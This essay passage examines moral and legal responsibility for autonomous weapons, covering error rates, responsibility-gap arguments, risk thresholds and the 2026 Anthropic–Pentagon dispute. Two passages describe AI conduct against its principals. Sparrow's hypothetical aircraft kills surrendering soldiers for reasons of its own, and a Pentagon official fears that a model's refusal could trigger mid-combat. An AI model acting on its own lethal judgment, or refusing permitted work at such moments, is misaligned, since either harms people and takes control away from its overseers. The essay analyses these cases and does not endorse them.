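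Human soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake, and criminal law usually excuses them too. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the gap is not new, and that it would be unfair to close it by punishing careful people. This reply is good for the commander who hit the radio mast but weaker for the one who launched over the town, because the ICC's strict standard may protect someone who knowingly took an unreasonable risk. Stating an error rate makes it harder for commanders to claim they could not have foreseen a mistake, but it does not close the gap at the ICC, where foreseeing a risk is not enough to convict.

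Another reply is that a state may owe reparation under the law of state responsibility even when no individual is guilty. Human Rights Watch and the clinic answered this kind of argument by saying that compensation without fault does not condemn anyone for the killing. That is true, but the families of the two technicians might still prefer compensation to a trial that would probably end in an acquittal.

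In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious violations of IHL caused by autonomous weapons, without proof that anyone intended them. She compared this to peacetime law, under which people injured in an accident can often sue for compensation even if nobody has committed a crime. In *War Torts* (2022), she proposed making states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war.

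Under such a system, a state could use a reliable error rate to estimate its compensation bill in advance. If it owed $2 million for each wrongful strike, a campaign of 5,000 attacks would cost it about $10 million in compensation at an error rate of 0.1%, and about $2 million at 0.02%. The state would then have a financial reason to spend up to $8 million on reducing the rate, even if no one could prove in court that anyone had been careless.

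One objection to war torts is that a rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. Another is that liability for autonomous weapons alone could encourage armies to use older weapons that kill more people. Crootof's broader 2022 proposal largely avoids the second problem because it does not depend on the type of weapon. It could also keep criminal penalties for people who deliberately attack civilians. The greatest obstacle is probably political, since states would have to agree to pay for harm that the law now allows them to cause.

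### What the records must show

Under any of these systems, investigators need to reconstruct what the munition did and what people knew before the launch. The table lists records that would help them after the strike on the radio mast.

| Question | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Did the munition work as designed? | Software version, signals received, the match and its confidence score, position and time |
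| Did the launch meet the approved conditions? | Legal review, manual, search boundary and the survey used by the crew |
| What did the commander know? | Test reports, warnings and reports of earlier errors, with proof of who received them |
| Could anyone have stopped the attack? | State of the radio link, images on the supervisor's screen and any order to abort |
| Was the error part of a pattern? | Records of every launch, including attacks that went well |

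Ordinary military records often leave out much of this, so autonomous weapons could make investigations easier. Britain told the GGE in 2018 that the automatic recording such weapons would need might improve accountability, and the United States has made a similar argument. But the munition destroys itself when it attacks, so it would have to transmit its log before impact, and an enemy could jam the transmission. The crew could at least keep a copy of the software, the search boundary and the launch order.

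Investigators cannot tell from a log of inputs and outputs why a neural network mistook the mast for a radar. They could learn more by running the recorded signal through the same version of the software and changing one feature at a time to see when the match disappears. This would require the original signal as well as the confidence score, and the manufacturer would have to keep old versions of the software after each update.

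Bo and colleagues suggest that engineers list and classify possible failures during development, which would help investigators distinguish accidents from breaches. The list would also be evidence of which failures the manufacturer had foreseen. But engineers shouldn't decide in advance that a type of failure is an innocent accident, because a sensor fault that was unforeseeable the first time could be evidence of negligence if it happens a fifth time.

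Records of what people knew are as important as the munition's log. If a test report warns about a certain airport radar but nobody can show that the commander received it, the report is weak evidence of the commander's knowledge, though it may still count against the state. Outside investigators usually depend on the state under investigation for the records. An army could use its own logs to clear its commanders while refusing to let anyone else examine those logs.

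## Is anyone morally responsible for a harm foreseen only as a probability?

A criminal court would probably acquit the commander whose munition hit the radio mast and killed two technicians. But people can deserve blame for things that are not crimes, so an acquittal would not settle whether anyone is morally responsible for the deaths. Some philosophers argue that nobody could be responsible for what certain autonomous weapons do, and that this makes the weapons wrong to use. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) separates this claim from practical worries that better policy might resolve, such as the spread of the weapons.

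### The responsibility-gap argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) started from the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its user through the manual, which describes how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

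Machines that learn after they leave the factory don't fit this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them. He did not propose banning such machines, because he thought society could not realistically do without them.

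Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not made a targeting error. It has reasons of its own, such as the military cost of guarding prisoners. Combining the two papers, the argument runs:

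1. It is wrong to use a weapon if there is typically nobody whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We can justly hold people responsible only for what they control.
3. Programmers do not control an autonomous weapon's choices, because it learns from experience and may do things they neither predicted nor encouraged.
4. Commanders do not control its choices either, because their orders influence what it does without determining it.
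5. The weapon itself cannot be responsible, because punishment requires suffering and nobody can make a machine suffer in the relevant sense.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the opening premise as a minimal form of respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemies, he argues, we treat them like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why the deaths occurred. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war. A weapon fails his test only if nobody is responsible for the deaths it typically causes. A munition that errs in only 0.1% of its attacks may still fail. Its commander is clearly responsible for the other 99.9%, but Sparrow is especially concerned with civilian deaths, and nearly all the civilians the munition kills may die in the 0.1%.

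### Where the argument depends on unpredictability

Matthias's version depends on unpredictability throughout. He considered in a footnote whether statistics could help, and wrote that even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. If that were right, no error rate could help establish who is responsible for the munition's mistakes.

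The footnote's argument is too broad, because it also applies to candles and howitzers, which come with no guarantee against errors either. Matthias's account of manuals suggests a better answer. If the munition's manual states that it strikes the wrong object in 0.1% of attacks under listed conditions, an occasional wrong strike is part of its stated behaviour, and a crew that launches it accepts that risk. Matthias came close to this view when he discussed an automated cancer test that gives false alarms so that it will rarely miss a cancer. He thought we could not justly hold the programmer responsible for the false alarms if people clearly knew the test's limitations beforehand.

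Sparrow, by contrast, states that unpredictability alone does not create a responsibility gap. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can always predict what it will do, using it is like firing long-range artillery. The officer accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place and remains responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks a gap arises only when a weapon chooses its own targets in some stronger sense, acting on something like its own beliefs and values. He admits that this stronger sense remains somewhat mysterious.

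Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers shows that error rates are not his main concern. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. Yet the adult who sends the child does not control the child's decisions, and the child is too young to be fully responsible. On this view, changing the error rate would neither close nor open the responsibility gap. A munition that compares radar signals with a stored library makes no decisions of this kind, so its commander cannot use Sparrow's argument as an excuse.

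*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) argues that the comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it. By the same reasoning, an officer who relies on a nearly autonomous but unfit machine is responsible for the result. This is convincing if the officer had reason to know that the machine was unfit, but less helpful for a machine that passed every reasonable test and then killed two technicians.

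### Controlling the risk without controlling the result

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that if nobody is responsible for a harm caused by an autonomous weapon, the reason is not a lack of control, because the commander controls the risk even without controlling each result. In his example, a drone ordered to attack legitimate targets mistakes surrendering soldiers for them. He thinks control over the risk is enough to partly ground the commander's responsibility, provided the commander could have chosen not to deploy the drone.

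It is less clear what the commander is responsible for. Himmelreich points out that a person can be responsible without being to blame, by being answerable, with a duty to explain their actions and perhaps to apologise. The commander who hit the mast seems answerable in this sense. The technicians' families can reasonably ask why the launch was worth the risk, and the commander cannot reply that the software selected the mast, because the commander decided to launch. But this argument shows more clearly that the commander is responsible for the 0.1% risk than for the two deaths.

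To be responsible for a risk, the commander must also have known about it, or been in a position to know. Matthias treats the opacity of neural networks as part of the loss of control. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system, and warns that they may lead users to underestimate the chance of mistakes. He compares soldiers who use an opaque system with soldiers who work with animals. A dog handler can know that a dog bites when startled without understanding its brain, and would deserve blame for letting off fireworks beside it. If Wood is right, opacity alone does not excuse a commander who knew when the munition was likely to fail.

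Explanations matter more after an attack, when the families ask why the munition struck the mast. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute, shares the British and American view that automatic records could improve accountability, and adds that human decisions in war have always been opaque. It argues that the ethical problem is behaviour that may be "insufficiently predictable", rather than machines' inability to bear responsibility. But even good records would not give the families the kind of reason Sparrow has in mind, because a match between two signals is not anyone's reason for killing the technicians.

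Other philosophers also deny that there is a moral gap. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. Miller holds that leaders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable share responsibility for the harm with any designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information. Miller's view is plausible when all of them knew of a serious danger, but it does not show that anyone did wrong when the danger was small and they had good reasons to accept it.

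### Failures that a justified standard allows

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault, but they don't think this makes a weapon wrong to use. They start with an engineer who designs a bridge to carry vehicles of up to five tons, and an inspector who approves it. If the bridge collapses because someone drives a seven-ton lorry onto it, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it withstand such a flood might have done more good elsewhere.

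A product's "tolerance level" is the degree of reliability required of it. For some products, a single case can't show whether the product meets that level. Suppose a malaria drug is acceptable only if it causes hallucinations in no more than one in 1,000 patients. One hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug is acceptable, because that depends on how many others have hallucinated. The company that sells the drug is responsible for the harm and may owe the patient compensation. But if the drug meets a justified tolerance level, the company is not blameworthy, because it did everything morality required.

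By this reasoning, governments are to blame for the harm a weapon does if they fail to set a proper standard, engineers if they fail to build to it, and commanders if they use the weapon outside its stated conditions. Even if everyone does their part, there may be some wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants. Such an attack would infringe the civilian's right not to be attacked, but would not violate it if using the weapon was permissible overall.

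This moves the moral question from the single attack to the choice of standard. Someone decided that an error rate of 0.1% was good enough, even though a long campaign would probably include some wrongful attacks. If the standard was too lax, the people who set it deserve blame for the extra deaths, even if every crew followed its instructions. The comparison with the flood may also be too generous, because engineers can often reduce recognition errors by spending more on data, sensors or tests, whereas they cannot make heavy rain less frequent. A government that calls an error unavoidable should therefore be able to say how much it would have cost to prevent.

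### Moral luck

Suppose two commanders launch identical munitions. They have read the same test report and surveyed their search areas equally well, and each launch has a 0.1% chance of going wrong. One munition destroys a military radar, and the other hits the mast and kills the technicians. Philosophers call it moral luck when the blame someone deserves seems to depend on things outside their control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in the 1970s.

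The two commanders imposed the same risk for the same reasons, so they deserve the same blame for imposing it. If the launches were reasonable, neither deserves any. Yet only one killed anyone, and we would think it strange if that commander felt no worse than the other. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and called what the driver feels "agent-regret". Such a driver may owe the child's family an explanation that a bystander does not, even though he does not deserve punishment.

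The question is harder if both launches were unreasonable. Suppose the commanders instead launch the original munition over the town, where about 68% of its matches are wrong, and one commander's munition happens to hit a military radar while the other's kills civilians. Both deserve blame for taking the risk, but people disagree about whether the one who killed civilians deserves more. Luck is the only difference between them, which is a reason to blame them equally. But we usually regard killing people as worse than endangering them, and the families of the dead have a complaint that nobody can make against the lucky commander.

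| | Nobody is wrongly killed | Civilians die |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable launch | No blame | No blame, but a duty to explain and perhaps to repair the harm |
| Unreasonable launch | Blame for the risk | Blame for the risk and, on some views, additional blame for the deaths |

An army that investigates only when civilians die will often investigate commanders who were careful. Suppose careful commanders make 900 launches, each with a 0.1% chance of a wrongful attack, while careless commanders skip the survey and make 100 launches, each with a 1% chance. On average, the careful commanders cause 0.9 wrongful attacks and the careless ones cause 1.0, so careless commanders cause only slightly more than half of the total. About 99 of the 100 careless launches harm nobody, so the army would never examine them. It would find more of the carelessness if it also reviewed a sample of launches that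 harmed nobody.

Luck makes much less difference to a general who orders a long campaign. If 5,000 attacks each have an independent 0.1% chance of error, there is about a 98% chance that between one and ten will go wrong. Even if ordering the campaign is not a crime, the general cannot dismiss the resulting deaths as bad luck. The general foresaw roughly how many attacks would go wrong, and should be able to justify accepting them.

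### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose filling the gap with a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing voluntarily accepts responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That person might have no other causal link to the weapon's actions, and would receive the prestige of an office in return.

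In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a more demanding approach, the "moral gambit". As *A Moral Bind?* (2023) describes it, a military may use an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. That person hopes nothing will go wrong but agrees to answer for it if something does. Taddeo and Blanchard require that this responsibility fall fairly on people who played a key part in bringing about the weapon's effects, and that these people accept it as a judgement on their own moral character rather than as holders of a rank. Taddeo and Blanchard also propose institutional safeguards, and they permit the gambit only for non-lethal autonomous weapons.

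They classify a weapon as lethal or non-lethal by the purpose of its use, not by its effects. A weapon used to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal even though it may kill someone by accident. The radar-hunting munition seems to qualify as non-lethal, at least when used against radars with no crew nearby. This rule restricts weapons meant to kill people, but it does little to protect bystanders, who face the same danger whatever the purpose of the attack.

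A stated error rate also leaves fewer failures for the gambit to cover. A commander who knows that 0.1% of attacks go wrong has predicted that any given attack might, so responsibility for that risk can rest on what the commander knew. The gambit is needed only for failures outside the tested conditions, such as an error caused by a type of transmitter that nobody had thought to include in the trials.

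Blame depends on what people did and what they knew, not on whether they accepted responsibility. A commander who refuses responsibility and then launches the original munition over the town is just as blameworthy as one who accepted it. Now suppose a general at a distant headquarters has signed a statement accepting responsibility in advance for every launch, and a careful crew hits the mast. The general has done nothing worse than if the munition had hit a military radar, so blaming the general for the deaths would only provide a scapegoat.

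A signature can create other obligations, however. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend cannot, even though the guarantor has done nothing wrong. Similarly, an officer who accepts responsibility for a weapon can take on a duty to answer questions from victims' families and see that they receive compensation. Having to sign may also make the officer more careful, because signing without reading the test report is blameworthy. But this works only if the officer is free to refuse, and refusing may be difficult in an army.

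Sparrow objects that holding commanding officers responsible for things they could not control risks punishing them unfairly. This is a good objection to punishment, but a much weaker one to a duty to explain, or to a duty to compensate if the state pays.

### Civilians who did not consent

The technicians, unlike the officer who accepts responsibility, agreed to nothing. They also had no share in the military benefit. Simpson and Müller take this problem seriously because they reject the view that a weapon is acceptable whenever it reduces total deaths. They rely on the philosopher James Lenman's "Precaution Thesis", which requires people who impose a risk to take all reasonable precautions, and to do so in a way that they could justify to each person affected.

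The table adapts an example they use to explain this. Each of 20 million people starts with a one-in-500,000 chance of dying.

| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
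| Remove the risk for half the people and halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting risk onto a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it puts a million people in five times as much danger as before, for the sake of others. Removing the risk for half the people is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons can be like this last policy, because the attacker's soldiers escape danger altogether and civilians on the other side face less danger than they would from human soldiers.

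They therefore require that the weapons expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as technologically feasible. They reject the view that a state may increase the danger to enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers. They think some weapons could meet both conditions, for example in the air, under water or when searching for armoured vehicles, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

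An error rate per attack cannot show that a weapon meets the first condition, because civilians face the risk from every attack in the campaign. Suppose human crews would make 100 attacks and strike the wrong object in 1% of them. If autonomous munitions do so in 0.5% of attacks but are so cheap that the army makes 1,000 attacks, the expected number of strikes on the wrong object rises from one to five.

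The average risk may also fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose 10,000 people live near air-defence batteries and 1,000 live near civilian airports. Bombing by human crews exposes the first group to a one-in-1,000 chance of death and the second to one in 100,000, for about ten expected deaths. The munition misses its aim point less often but sometimes mistakes airport radars for military ones, so the chances become one in 5,000 and one in 500. Expected deaths fall to four, but the risk to people near the airports rises 200-fold. An army could not justify this increase to them by citing the lower average. It could keep the airports outside the search area, and the requirement to take all reasonable precautions would normally oblige it to.

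Simpson and Müller's choice of baseline is also open to question. They compare autonomous weapons to a dam that protects villagers from natural floods. The dam might collapse, but the villagers are safer overall with it. In war, however, the army offering the safer weapon also creates the original danger. The technicians could reply that their risk should be compared with not being attacked at all. This reply is strong if the attack was unjustified, because a more accurate weapon does not make it right to attack. If the army was justified in attacking the radar and would otherwise have used a more dangerous weapon, the technicians had reason to prefer the munition, even though nobody asked them.

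Even then, the civilians harmed would have carried a risk for somebody else's benefit. If a drug company may owe compensation for a side effect that is not its fault, there is also a moral case for Rebecca Crootof's proposal that states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts in war.

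## How predictable is predictable enough?

No design or test removes error entirely, so anyone who would permit autonomous weapons has to decide how much error to accept. Some people would set the standard by comparing the weapon with human soldiers, others by comparing it with older weapons. Some ask for the lowest practicable risk, or for a limit that varies with the target and surroundings. Others think no level of accuracy would make it acceptable for an autonomous weapon to attack people, because their objection isn't about mistakes.

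### At least as good as a soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known supporter of the human baseline. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that robots need not be perfect in war as long as they behave better than soldiers, and that they might one day do so. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it can wait to be sure of a target when a soldier would shoot in self-defence. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property.

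If an army is going to attack anyway, civilians are safer with whichever attacker makes fewer mistakes. But the survey measured misconduct, not misidentification. A munition that never takes revenge may still be worse than a soldier at telling an ambulance from a troop carrier.

The comparison also needs a reliable human error rate, which nobody has. In *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated air strikes in northern Iraq by the US-led coalition against Islamic State. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in about one of every 157 strikes in Iraq, but the journalists found them in about one in five strikes in the areas they surveyed. An autonomous weapon that killed civilians in 5% of its attacks would have about eight times the coalition's official rate but only a quarter of the rate the journalists found.

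Neither figure measures recognition errors, because a strike on the right building can kill people next door and a strike on the wrong one may kill nobody. An army could make a more direct comparison by giving human crews and the munition the same recorded signals to identify, but crews tested in a quiet room would not be frightened or exhausted, as they might be in combat. The army would also have to choose which people to test. The realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon is often a trained crew advised by a good classifier, which may be much harder to outperform than a soldier alone.

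Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, expects people to demand far more competence from a weapon than from a human in the same conditions. One soldier's bad judgement affects one unit, whereas the same mistake in software could recur in hundreds or thousands of weapons. On this view, the average soldier's competence is too low a standard for a weapon, even if someone could measure it.

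### More accurate, with more errors

Suppose human crews make 100 attacks a month and strike the wrong object in 2% of them, while autonomous munitions make 500 and strike the wrong object in 1%. The munitions are more accurate but cause five wrongful attacks, while the crews cause two. The earlier comparison of crews with cheap munitions showed the same pattern. To cause no more than two wrongful attacks, the munitions would need an error rate of 0.4% or lower.

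Whether five errors are worse than two depends on whether crews would otherwise have made the extra 400 attacks. If they would have made them later at the same error rate, they would have made ten errors in total, so the munitions halve the number. If the army makes the extra attacks only because the munitions are cheap and put no pilots at risk, people near those 400 targets face a danger they otherwise would not have. This second case is a serious possibility, because armies want autonomous weapons partly to attack more often with fewer people.

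The error count also leaves out how much harm each error does. In the table, the crews' large bombs kill an average of six civilians per wrongful attack, while the munitions' small warheads kill one.

| | Human crews | Autonomous munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 500 |
| Error rate per attack | 2% | 1% |
| Wrongful attacks | 2 | 5 |
| Civilians killed in wrongful attacks | 12 | 5 |
| Correct attacks | 98 | 495 |

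The munitions have half the error rate, but their use results in two and a half times as many errors and fewer than half as many deaths. Supporters could cite the error rate or the deaths, and opponents could cite the number of errors.

Missed targets can also lead to deaths. For example, a weapon might be used against 100 rocket launchers firing at a city. On a permissive setting it destroys 95 launchers and makes four wrongful attacks, and on a strict setting it destroys 70 and makes one. If each wrongful attack kills two people, six fewer people die near the launchers on the strict setting. But that setting leaves 25 more launchers in action, and if each of those kills an average of 0.3 people in the city, 7.5 more people die there.

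A commander may not simply add these numbers together, because the duty of distinction doesn't allow an army to attack civilians in one place to save them in another. But calling the strict setting safer without mentioning the city would be misleading, because the setting determines who is in danger as well as how great the danger is.

### Older weapons and practicable risk

Comparing the munition with existing weapons avoids some of the problems with human data, because engineers can measure how artillery and bombs perform on a test range. The United States made a similar argument in a 2018 paper for the GGE, claiming that autonomous functions could help weapons strike military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians. A more accurate munition is an improvement if the army would otherwise fire an inaccurate rocket at the same radar.

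Comparing a new weapon with an old one can set too low a standard, because the army chooses the old one. Almost any weapon would be better than the rockets that hit Zagreb in 1995. A new weapon can also be better on average but shift the danger to other people, such as those who live near civilian airports.

A requirement to make the risk as low as practicable needs no such comparison. Simpson and Müller want the risk to civilians to be as low as technology allows, and Hua wants the probability of legal compliance to be as high as is feasible. Similarly, British safety law has required employers since a 1949 coal mine case to reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Such a standard rises as technology improves, so a manufacturer can't indefinitely justify a weapon by showing that it outperforms a 1970s howitzer.

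However, a weapon could meet this standard and still be terrible, if nobody knew a practicable way to improve it. British regulators deal with this problem by also setting a ceiling on risk. They normally treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year to a member of the public as intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce it. Under a similar ceiling for weapons, an army would sometimes have to give up a weapon it could not improve.

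### What other dangerous industries accept

Other fields have had to put numbers on acceptable danger, and they rarely use the share of decisions that go wrong.

| Field | Limit or goal |
|---|---|
| Airliners | Fewer than about one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours |
| US commercial rocket launches | An average of at most one death or serious injury among the public per 10,000 launches, and at most a one-in-a-million risk to any one person per launch |
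| US nuclear power | A nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents |

If the improved munition errs in 0.1% of attacks and each error kills two civilians, it kills an average of 0.002 civilians per attack, 20 times the American limit for a rocket launch. The comparison is harsh, because launch regulators protect their own public in peacetime, and the law of war permits some civilian deaths that no regulator would. But weapons policy could copy the rocket rule's use of limits on both the total harm and the risk to each person, which prevent a company from meeting the rule by concentrating all the danger on one village.

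Aviation regulators also set stricter limits on more severe failures. They allow a failure that might kill a few people to occur about once in ten million flight hours, and one that makes the crew's work much harder to occur about once in 100,000.

The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), combines severity and probability in a similar way. It classes any accident that could kill someone as catastrophic, and rates the risk as high if the probability of such an accident over an item's life is at least one in 1,000. The munition makes one attack in its life, so an error rate of 0.1% would put it at that threshold. The standard mainly covers accidents rather than mistaken targets, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a military safety engineer would not consider 0.1% especially low.

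Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical systems at the AI Now Institute, thinks that military AI is not being held to such thresholds. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West trace today's accepted levels of risk to the first analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War. They argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, and have used talk of an arms race to justify accepting more danger. They call this "safety revisionism". They want general-purpose AI models in military systems to meet the same established thresholds as any other component. They also want the acceptable level of harm to human life to be decided through democratic deliberation rather than by technologists.

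Supporters of faster adoption would answer that waiting for proof also causes deaths, especially if an enemy fields its weapons first. Khlaaf and West think lower thresholds would damage American security too, and this seems right at least for a weapon that fails without warning during a battle. Their proposal is harder to apply to civilians in another country. Voters can decide how much danger to accept from a nuclear plant near their homes, but people near the munition's targets usually have no vote in the state that launches it.

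### A limit that varies with the target

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, favours allowing different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. He said in March 2026 that the military was developing procedures for this, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. A human operator might not be able to identify the target by eye, and in Michael's view an autonomous counterattack would carry little risk because it would happen in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

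The sliding scale is most convincing in cases like these, where there is little nearby for the weapon to hit by mistake. Devitt gives a similar example, the Phalanx gun that defends ships. In automatic mode, it checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship and whether its speed falls within set limits. Devitt is slightly too optimistic in considering this safe because only offensive weapons could meet the criteria. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of radar decoys released by the battleship *Missouri*, and several rounds hit the battleship, though nobody was hurt.

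The main objection to a sliding scale is that somebody has to set it. S. Kate Conroy (2024), who previously published as Devitt, observes in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* that what counts as "predictable enough" is likely to be subjective and to depend on military objectives. A commander who is eager to destroy a target has a reason to judge the surroundings less dangerous than they are. States could reduce this temptation by fixing the required levels of predictability for deserts, open sea and towns before anyone has a particular target in mind.

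### What an operator has to know

Philosophers have traditionally described knowledge as justified true belief. Devitt's 2021 chapter applies this idea to weapons, which helps explain why a commander needs more than a correct belief about an attack. Suppose a commander launches the original munition over the town, where only 32% of its matches are military radars, and feels sure that it will strike one. If it does, the belief was true only by luck. Devitt compares an expert archer, who reads the wind and waits for a lull, with a novice who shoots rashly and may hit the bullseye without controlling the arrow.

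Even a justified belief can be true by luck. In one of Devitt's examples, an enemy feeds a tank crew false data showing civilians in front of a building. By coincidence, civilians really are walking past. The data feed has always been reliable, so the crew has good reason to believe it, and the belief is true. But the crew would have believed the same thing even if the street had been empty.

Devitt takes a stricter condition from the philosopher Robert Nozick that deals with this case. A person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. A belief based only on an error rate fails this condition. A commander who expects the improved munition to hit a radar because 99.9% of its attacks go right would expect the same before the one attack that hits a radio mast. To meet the condition, the commander would need evidence about the particular attack, such as a camera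 image of the object or a survey showing no masts in the area.

Like Wood, Devitt doesn't require operators to understand every internal step of the software. A thermometer can give us justified beliefs about temperature even if we can't explain how it works, as long as its readings are reliable and somebody has checked them. For higher-risk decisions, Devitt also wants "reflective" knowledge, which includes understanding where a belief came from and how it might be wrong.

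Devitt describes an imaginary drone that switches between these standards. It uses probabilities to navigate and to classify what its camera sees, and revises them as evidence arrives. Before it targets anyone, it has to pass further checks that involve human input and control. This is another version of the sliding scale, in which the limit depends on what the drone is about to do as well as where it is. She asks how competent such a drone would have to be before any authority released it into combat, but gives no figure.

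By 2024 she doubted that predictability deserved so much attention. She argued that people had meticulously planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current wars, using AI that did exactly what they asked. A commander who wants to terrorise a town can do so with a perfectly predictable munition. This is a strong objection to treating predictability as sufficient, but a much weaker argument that predictability is unimportant, because a well-meaning commander with an erratic weapon can also kill civilians.

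Conroy would put more effort into other measures. She thinks the easiest is reinforcing legal reviews of weapons, and that training operators to consider the effects on civilians is harder. The most difficult and expensive would be a detailed, constantly updated picture of where civilians are, with tools for testing the likely consequences of an attack before ordering it. This would also make a weapon's effects more predictable to its crew.

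### Weapons that target people

Devitt's chapter opens with a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons. A little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, but Scharre thought a weapon programmed to kill lawful targets might have. Testers who measured only whether the weapon identified lawful targets would have recorded that attack as a success.

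Some critics think autonomous killing involves a wrong that better accuracy cannot remove. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called in 2013 for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots and argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. Peter Asaro had argued in 2012 that a decision to kill is legitimate only if a human makes it. On this view, even an enemy fighter is owed a human's judgment about whether they, in particular, should die. A weapon that kills people because they match a pattern does so without that judgment, so it would be unacceptable even if its error rate were zero.

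Critics of the dignity argument note that artillery crews rarely see the people they kill, and that being torn apart by a shell is not dignified. A civilian might also reasonably prefer a less dignified weapon that was less likely to kill her. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, concluded in 2019 that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone, partly because the word has many meanings.

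The comparison with artillery shows that the dignity argument, if it is right, may also condemn weapons that aren't autonomous, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Someone who accepts the argument can still judge a munition that attacks unmanned radars by its accuracy, since nobody intends to kill a person with it. The disagreement is sharpest over weapons that search for human fighters, where more testing would not persuade people like Asaro.

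### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fell out publicly over whether such models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

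Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but wrote that today's frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day. This standard is close to Arkin's human baseline, though Amodei also asked for guardrails that he said did not yet exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable.

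Michael was worried about a different kind of unreliability, that a model would fail to act when it should. Fortune (2026) reports his fear that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during a fight and left American troops at risk. Amodei's main concern was that a model would attack when it shouldn't. As with the strict and permissive settings of the weapon that hunts rocket launchers, making one kind of failure less likely can make the other more likely, so each man could sincerely call the other's position unsafe.

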